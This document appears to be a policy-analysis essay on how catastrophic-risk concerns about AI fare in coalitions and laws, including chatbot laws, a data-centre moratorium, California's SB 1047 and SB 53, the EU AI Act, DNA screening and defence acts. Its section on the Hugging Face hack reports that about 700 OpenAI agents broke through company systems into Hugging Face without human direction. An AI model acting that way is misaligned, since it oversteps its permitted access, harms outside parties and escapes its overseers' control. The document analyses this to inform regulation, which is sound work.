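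Leicht's argument, made in 2025 before data centres became a major election issue, relies on reasoning and analogy. Opposition to data centres grew whether or not safety advocates approved, so advocates had to choose whether to join it.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed a form of cooperation that doesn't require a movement or shared beliefs. It addressed a split between researchers who worked on AI's present harms, such as biased software, and those who worked on the long-term dangers of more advanced systems. Stix and Maas borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who need to act soon but can't settle a deeper disagreement agree on a specific measure and leave the reasons aside. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human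 Rights in this way.

Stix and Maas suggest rules on publishing AI research that criminals could misuse. One group might support the rules to protect vulnerable people from fraud, and the other to establish a habit of caution before systems become more dangerous. Stix and Maas make similar suggestions for military AI and disinformation. They also cite the scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s, whose united position on concrete policy helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

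In this kind of agreement, Stix and Maas have in mind a single measure that both sides want. If a duty to let independent auditors examine a model served both parents and people worried about catastrophe, neither could drop it without losing something. The joint bill in the voting example is different because each side wants its own half, so an amendment can remove one half and keep the other side's support.

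Real measures often fall between the two. A legislature could keep the auditors but limit them to checking for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Parents would lose little, but the auditors would no longer check whether models assist with pathogens or attempt to escape human control. Advocates would need to protect both the audit and the list of what it covers.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements have several weaknesses. An agreement may break down as soon as circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. They consider it a stopgap. Acting early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better one. They are most worried about agreements on vague principles. The statement "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests would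 commit developers to specific requirements.

### Companion chatbots

New York and California passed the first state laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers users of all ages. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to remind people during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

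California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must publish their procedures for preventing conversations that encourage suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

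These duties would do very little to reduce catastrophic risk. They apply to a product in use, so a company could meet all of them while training a far more capable model without any outside check. The annual reports might give some officials experience of getting information from AI companies, but a suicide prevention office is unlikely to build expertise in dangerous capabilities.

Earlier proposals in California went further. The first text of Senate Bill 243 required regular third-party audits, one of the four measures that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for. Legislators removed the audits before passage, and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, withdrew its support after late amendments. On the day Governor Newsom signed the bill, he vetoed a stricter one, Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable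 of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared this would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

The vetoed bill came closer than either law to requiring developers to establish safety before release. Child-safety advocates had asked for it to protect children and did not need an argument about extinction. This supports the claim that a narrow concern can produce a demand for strong rules. The governor rejected the bill but accepted notices and procedures, which supports the warning about shallow measures.

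Audits were proposed again in January 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly put forward a California ballot measure that included independent audits of risks to children. A leading developer was thus willing to support outside audits, at least on this subject. The proposed audits covered only child safety, which is the limit described above.

Companies also influence these laws through definitions. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their main products. A law that covers only chatbots sold as companions may not apply to a general assistant that millions of teenagers use. Such a law would leave out the systems that matter most for catastrophic risk, because frontier developers mainly sell general assistants.

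The closest real example of the joint bill was Utah's House Bill 286, which combined public safety with child protection. The White House opposed it, despite having proposed to leave state child-safety laws in place, and the legislature ended its session without passing it. Adding child protection didn't save the rest of the bill. One case can't show that it never does, and the five-bloc example doesn't include a president's opposition.

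States kept passing AI laws to protect minors during 2026. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described these laws as filling a gap left by Congress. In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. It would create a national framework for chatbot providers on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

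Senator Schiff also sponsors the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. He has put child safety and frontier oversight in separate bills. Republicans can therefore support one without accepting the other, and members amending the child-safety bill can't remove the frontier duties, because they are in a different bill. But the MONITOR Act gets no votes from members who only want to protect children.

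### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

A pause on building data centres combines more concerns than any other proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on 25 March 2026. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". An Associated Press report published by PBS the same day, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), explained the bill in terms of workers, consumers and the environment, and described it as unlikely to advance.

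Both descriptions fit the Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Its findings quote company leaders on mass unemployment and surveillance, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and a later one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

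The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. A site counts if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The pause would last until Congress had passed laws that met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
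- Workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if local communities can reject them.

The first condition bears most directly on catastrophic risk. A reviewer with the power to refuse approval could keep a dangerous model off the market. But the bill leaves the whole scheme to a later law and doesn't say who would review models or what tests they would use. It also covers only released products, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

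The pause itself could reduce risk in another way, by slowing the growth of computing power and giving governments more time. How much time is uncertain, because existing data centres could keep training models and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the export ban might slow AI development worldwide more than the domestic pause would, if officials could enforce it.

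The pause would also put pressure on the industry, which could resume building only after Congress had passed the other laws. This is cleverer than a simple package because it gives companies a reason to want an approval system they would otherwise oppose. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could lift the pause, require data centres to pay for their own electricity, and leave out the review of AI products.

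The reporting rules suggest which concerns the drafters had worked out in detail. Each quarter the Energy Department would publish information on every AI data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, waste water, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, local agreements and subsidies. It wouldn't have to report which models anyone had trained there or how much computing power the training used, though regulators would need both to monitor dangerous AI development.

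Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from her office, summarises the bill's safety condition by listing threats to working families, privacy, civil rights and "long-term economic and social stability". The corresponding list in the Senate text ends with the future of humanity. The change fits Leicht's expectation that the most familiar concerns become more prominent as a coalition grows, although the House list comes from a press release rather than the bill itself, and Ocasio-Cortez also spoke of "existential harm" to society in the same announcement.

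### What governments did about data centres

New York was the first state to impose a pause on data centres. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 the legislature passed a package that included a one-year halt on permits and measures to protect households. Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order on 14 July. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that the order stopped projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials studied their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. By then, legislatures in 14 states had considered restrictions. Maine's had approved a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

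According to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), Hochul's order is meant to protect the environment and the energy grid for up to a year. The order doesn't require anyone to examine an AI model. It might slow the growth of computing power slightly, but a company can build in another state, and the grid study could lead to better rules for connecting data centres. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that on 2 December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul's desk. The bill's supporters included upstate residents and environmental advocates.

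Congress went in nearly the opposite direction. In September, Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill to protect households from data centres' energy costs because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. That month two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, shortly after midterm elections in which data centres had been a major issue. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. The president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

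The law directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The law also speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, expects it to accelerate data centre construction, because a shortage of power is the main obstacle.

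People who objected to data centres because of their electricity bills got much of what they wanted from the law. Most environmental groups opposed it. For anyone who had joined the campaign to slow AI down, the law was worse than none, because companies will probably be able to build faster. This law won a majority without a safety bloc, unlike in the voting example, where that bloc gets a small improvement and votes for it.

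The campaign for a moratorium probably did not cause this. Some version of permitting reform had been stuck in Congress for decades, and renewable energy companies, oil and gas companies and trade unions all had their own reasons to want it. As Kingdon would expect, its sponsors attached an old proposal to a new problem. Public anger about electricity bills gave them a popular argument, and the clauses on costs let members respond to angry constituents by voting for the law. It would probably have had strong support anyway, because the AI industry needs power.

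### Who asked for the provisions that matter

The texts make it possible to trace the provisions most relevant to catastrophic risk back to the people who promoted them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Provision most relevant to catastrophic risk | Who promoted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York chatbot laws | In force | Safety procedures; yearly reports in California | State legislators and child-safety advocates |
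| California's Assembly Bill 1064 | Vetoed in 2025 | No release to children if certain harms are foreseeable | Child-safety advocates |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Introduced, not law | Approval before release; pause on building; hardware export ban | Sanders, citing extinction among other dangers |
| New York's data-centre pause | In force since July 2026 | Slower growth of computing power in one state | Hochul, for the grid and the environment |
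| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Signed on 3 December | None; construction will probably speed up | Supporters of faster energy permits |

The provisions that could directly reduce catastrophic risk are in the moratorium bill, and Sanders included them partly because he takes that risk seriously. They did not grow out of a measure that began as a response to electricity bills. This counts against the hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to such rules by itself, though Trippenbach and colleagues never claimed it would. They said campaigners had to make the connection deliberately, and Sanders did. The bill that makes this connection most explicitly has not advanced, but its sponsors also asked for much else, so the safety clauses may not be the reason.

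The child-safety campaign supports the case for coalitions more than the laws alone suggest. Its members asked for audits and limits on release without prompting from people worried about extinction. By September 2026 Common Sense Media, which began with children's media, had also signed the letter to Senate leaders about catastrophic risk. This is some evidence that allies' aims, which are fixed in the voting example, can change. The summer's incidents with AI agents may have done more to change them than any coalition did.

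Data centres look less promising for cooperation. Parents and safety advocates can both want an outside examiner to test a model, even if they disagree about the tests. But a household that objects to its electricity bill has no reason to care what a data centre does once someone else pays for the power. Safety advocates could still work with such households on a local project, but they should expect to lose their support when the developer offers to cover the costs.

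The order in which bills pass may also matter. If Congress passes the SAFE KIDS Act before it votes on the MONITOR Act, parents' groups will need less support from safety advocates, and their help with the MONITOR Act will depend on whether they have come to want it for its own sake.

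## Catastrophic-risk measures presented as transparency, product safety, biosecurity or defence

Laws on chatbots or electricity bills have so far done little about catastrophic AI risk. Laws on transparency, product safety, biosecurity and defence have a better chance of addressing it, because officials in those fields already deal with dangerous products, pathogens or weapons. Four cases have produced detailed legal texts, so readers can compare the original concern with the duties that lawmakers wrote.

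### California: from safety duties to transparency

California's Senate Bill 1047 grew out of a fear of catastrophe, as its supporters openly said. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies warning that loss of control of AI could end in human extinction. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, originally proposed a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The version the legislature passed in August 2024 reduced the proposed body to a nine-member board with narrower duties.

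The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would still have imposed strict duties on developers. Before training a model, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm, and outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year.

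Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) quotes his worry that the bill might curtail innovation, but also his view that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". In his veto message, he called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", and R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* later quoted that phrase to criticise him.

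Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to look for that evidence. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. The report neither endorsed nor opposed any bill, but it gave Newsom the analysis he had said was missing and gave Wiener a list of measures that the governor would find awkward to reject, since his own experts had proposed them.

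Wiener already had a small bill before the legislature, Senate Bill 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047. About three weeks after the experts reported, he turned it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The July version still included independent audits, though only from 2030, but legislators dropped them before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

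The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), another staff analysis, lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, so the advocates were largely the same.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while innovation continued. The duties in the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) differ a good deal from those in the vetoed bill.

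| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow a framework of the company's own design |
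| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop the model promptly | No duty |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
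| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that do harm or threaten public safety | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose computing cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $20 million for a first harmful violation and $60 million for a second. SB 53 allows at most $1 million for either, which is too little to deter a large developer by itself.

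SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer decides what to promise. A developer with a vague framework is therefore less likely to face enforcement by the attorney general than one with a precise framework. A developer can also weaken its promises later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also narrowed the whistleblower protections proposed in SB 1047, which would have covered a developer's employees in general and many contractors. SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to late amendments. An engineer who happens to discover a danger in another part of the company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

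SB 53 is better than SB 1047 in a few respects. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This matters because a company could have a dangerous model long before it sells one. The legislature's findings in SB 53 also name loss of control as a possible catastrophe, which the findings in SB 1047 did only indirectly. The original concern therefore remained explicit, and the word "transparency" in the title described how little the state would require companies to do about it.

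### The Hugging Face hack and the return of SB 1047

SB 53 had its first serious test within seven months of taking effect. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models when about 700 of its AI agents broke through the company's systems and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Lecher (2026) reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that no human had directed them.

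*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded OpenAI had no duty to report the hack under SB 53. The law's definitions make this conclusion understandable. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

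Under SB 1047, an incident could have qualified even if nobody had been hurt. The bill's definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One lets the state certify organisations that verify AI systems, and the other sets up a register of auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Later that month, Newsom asked state agencies in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) for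 advice on embedding auditors in AI companies, independently checking the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of an incident.

The agencies' answer went beyond SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. In early December, developers still did not have to follow any of the recommendations.

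### Was transparency a first step?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It argues that AI changes too quickly to write good detailed rules in advance, so the state should first make companies produce evidence and then use it to write better rules. One of its contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California expert report on which SB 53 drew, so this isn't an outsider's assessment. But the argument is reasonable, and Newsom's order gives it some support. Two of his four questions concern documents and incident reports that SB 53 had created, and it's easier to ask for independent checks on a safety framework when companies already have to publish one.

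The other two questions, on embedded auditors and a kill switch, draw more on SB 1047. The evidence that changed Newsom's mind came from incidents, not through the reporting system, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the best known of them. The first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027.

SB 53 was therefore a weaker version of what its sponsors had wanted, though it has since become a partial foundation for something stronger. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, yearly audits would have begun in 2026. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe, but the delay was still a drawback that supporters of the first-step argument should take into account.

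Another drawback appeared in New York. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but they kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

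So California's compromise gave another state's governor a defensible reason to ask for less. It may also have made it easier to pass a law at all. Illinois has since adopted a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union: risky models in a product-safety law

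The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to create a single set of rules for AI products across the EU market. It didn't have catastrophic risk in mind. It borrowed from the laws that cover machinery, toys and medical devices, and made the rules stricter for more dangerous uses. Software that sorts job applications would face many requirements, and a spam filter almost none.

A general-purpose model isn't made for one particular use, so it didn't fit the Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, was among the groups that wanted the Act to cover such models. Many others wanted this for more ordinary reasons. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model, for example, can do little about flaws in that model, and would rather the law put some of the burden on whoever trained it.

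The argument over how the EU should regulate general-purpose AI models became urgent after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models". In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise in December put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk".

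The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, covering large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An explanatory passage lists help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control and self-copying models alongside disinformation and discrimination. Advocates of catastrophic-risk rules thus got their concern into the law as part of a longer list.

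Article 55 contains the main duties. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

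Advocates didn't get a requirement for government approval before release, and the Act excludes most research and development done before a model reaches the market. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, reduces this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

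Of the four cases, this one has probably produced the strongest rules in force. How much they reduce catastrophic risk depends on the Commission's AI Office, which has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough. Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the article since 2 August 2026.

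Later amendments mostly affected a different part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The rules on systemic risk, which legislators had added to the Act's product-safety system, kept their schedule and so took effect before much of that system. This may be partly luck, since the high-risk rules depend on detailed technical standards that weren't ready, while the few large developers covered by the systemic-risk rules could work from a code of practice.

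### Synthetic DNA: a new argument for an old proposal

Researchers often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Biosecurity specialists have long wanted these companies to check who their customers are and whether an order could contribute to a biological weapon. An American advisory board recommended screening standards in 2006, leading suppliers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and the US government issued guidance in 2010. Screening remained voluntary under all of these measures, so suppliers that screened orders bore costs that others could avoid.

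AI made the proposal more urgent in 2023. If AI systems could help more people plan an attack, checks on physical materials would become more important, because even an expert needs materials. That July Senator Ed Markey helped introduce a bill to require screening, along with other bills on AI's biological risks. In October President Biden used his order on AI to direct the White House science office to write a screening framework, citing the chance that AI would make synthetic DNA easier to misuse.

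The office used the conditions attached to research money, a tool that science officials know well. Its framework of April 2024 said that researchers with federal funding should buy only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. This went further than guidance, since a supplier that didn't screen would lose many customers. Advocates had wanted a universal legal requirement, but the framework put no duty on sales to privately funded buyers, and suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

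Screening could reduce catastrophic risk from misuse, but it would do almost nothing about loss of control. Unlike most AI rules, it works the same way whether a dangerous customer got help from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so officials don't need to settle how capable the latest model is.

Having two justifications also helped the idea survive a change of government. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions, with enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. In May 2025 Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace the framework itself within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers.

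In this case, biosecurity advocates already had a proposal and could attach it to AI as a new problem, much as transit advocates had attached theirs to pollution and then to fuel shortages. This reverses the usual worry about reframing, because AI safety advocates didn't disguise their concern as biosecurity. Both groups could support the result honestly. The risk for AI safety advocates is that a legislator may think the biological danger from AI has been dealt with and lose interest in testing the models.

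### Defence acts: planning for more advanced AI

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so members try to attach proposals that would struggle to get a vote of their own. Section 1535 of the act for 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

The original concern is harder to identify here than in California. Some people want the military to prepare for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) because they fear losing control of it, and others because they fear China will have it first. The section serves both groups. Under it, the committee must develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist now, and for reducing their risks. The committee must also study where the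 technology is heading and what rival countries are doing with it.

The stated purpose is military readiness, so the natural venue was the armed services committees in Congress, whose members write instructions for the Pentagon every year. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the new committee, so its conclusions could reach people with authority. But the section puts no duty on any frontier developer and doesn't let the committee stop a project.

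The earlier National Defense Authorization Act, for fiscal year 2025, deals with one catastrophic risk more directly. It declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The policy has no penalty attached, but it could still matter because officers and contractors who design command systems need to know what Congress expects.

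Negotiators removed a stronger economic measure from the final text of the 2026 act. The Senate's version would have required chip companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and some other countries. This might have slowed Chinese developers and helped American ones, so its effect on catastrophic risk is hard to predict.

The steering committee may be useful if its members take loss of control seriously, but they could also conclude that the main danger is moving too slowly. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027 and the committee expires at the end of that year, so the law's effect on risk was mostly unknown in December 2026.

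### How well the predictions fit

The judgements below are illustrations, because four chosen cases cannot establish how often reframed problems attract unintended solutions. The cases are well known and well documented, and all four ended in some official measure, whereas most proposals fail. They also aren't independent, since European and Californian officials drew on the same companies' safety practices. And because the laws are so famous, it's hard to judge who was blamed for each problem without being influenced by knowledge of the duties imposed.

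| Case | Do the duties fall on those blamed? | Is the remedy older than the problem? | Did the institution use familiar tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| DNA screening | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | No | Yes | Yes |

California fits the prediction from Stone's work. Supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53 blamed frontier developers, and both bills placed duties on those companies. But SB 1047 would have banned dangerous releases, while SB 53 requires developers to produce documents. Blame therefore helps predict whom a law will regulate, but it is of little use for predicting how strict the law will be.

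It fails more plainly in the other American cases. The new fear in 2023 was about AI models, yet the screening framework put its conditions on people who buy and sell DNA. They were in a position to stop the new danger, though nobody had accused them of creating it. In the defence act, the worry was partly about China and partly about the technology, but the act gave the duties to the Pentagon. Another section of the act fits, because it required the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems.

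DNA screening best supports Kingdon's prediction, because specialists had proposed it at least 17 years before Biden's order. The steering committee also has a close precedent, a committee on emerging technology that a defence act authorised at the start of 2021 and that included the same two senior officials.

California fits less neatly with the idea that solutions exist before the problems they are attached to, because its main remedy predates the law but came after the problem. The legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. But Anthropic published the first well-known framework of this kind in September 2023, some months after the statement on extinction risk had put the problem before governments. The European threshold fits even less well. Its drafters settled on counting training operations in late 2023, when they were already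 giving the problem their full attention, although the duty to assess "systemic risks" came from a 2022 EU law on large online platforms.

The prediction about institutions looks strongest, perhaps because it is the easiest to satisfy. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, a research office set conditions on grants, and Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee and write a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. The law is not specific to AI, and Lecher notes that it is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices.

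The EU rules use ordinary product-safety tools, such as technical files, incident reports and the power to withdraw a dangerous model. But a general-purpose model doesn't need the safety mark that a toy or a lift needs, and a new central office supervises it instead of the national authorities that usually inspect products. European legislators adapted product-safety law to the problem more than the theory would suggest.

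California could soon provide a harder test of the prediction. Its officials are familiar with emergency orders and inspections, but no state agency has ever limited how far a company may automate its own research. If the legislature adopted the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement and gave an agency the staff to enforce it, that would be clear evidence against the prediction.

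## What happens to a measure after it is adopted

If California capped recursive self-improvement, an agency would have to hire people to enforce the cap and tell them what counts as a violation. Those people would look for guidance in the purpose stated in the law's title and findings. Officials who join five years later may never have heard of the concern that motivated the first advocates.

### How a stated purpose guides officials and judges

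An office set up to protect children will hire child psychologists and consumer lawyers, but probably nobody who can test whether a model would help design a pathogen. Its director will have to show legislators results on child safety every year, so money spent on other dangers will be hard to justify, even if the law allows it.

Judges also use purpose, mostly when a text is unclear. In 2015 the US Supreme Court interpreted a badly drafted clause of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The majority chose the reading that preserved the Act's insurance subsidies, because Congress had passed the Act "to improve health insurance markets, not to destroy them". In 2020 the Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. The majority thought the words were clear, so it followed them even though few members of Congress in 1964 would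 have expected that result.

Suppose a chatbot law with a child-safety title requires developers to test for "serious harm". A company could argue that this means only harm to children, and a judge might well agree. The argument would fail if the law listed biological weapons by name. Advocates who accept a stated purpose other than their own therefore have a strong reason to insist on specific duties.

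### Groups with a stake

The stated purpose also affects who will defend a measure when its opponents return. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik found that lasting reforms break up the old policy subsystem and give people a reason to protect the new arrangement, often because they have invested money expecting it to continue.

Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), compare several American cases. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had shielded them from competition, so opponents of deregulation had no friendly agency left. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but didn't change Congress's rules for passing tax bills, and lobbyists got new loopholes. Model Cities, an anti-poverty programme of the 1960s, was meant for about a dozen cities. To win votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts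 eligible without raising the total budget. No district received enough money to make the programme worth fighting for, and it was merged into another fund within a few years.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited research finding that a federal programme has a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years, or 34 to 40% over the decade. He added that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to face repeal, because an angry opposing party can keep the argument going.

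A duty on frontier developers to publish safety documents has few defenders, because no particular group gains much from it. Mandatory audits would create such a group, because audit firms would hire staff and depend on the work. When California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53, they removed both a safeguard and an industry that would have lobbied for the law.

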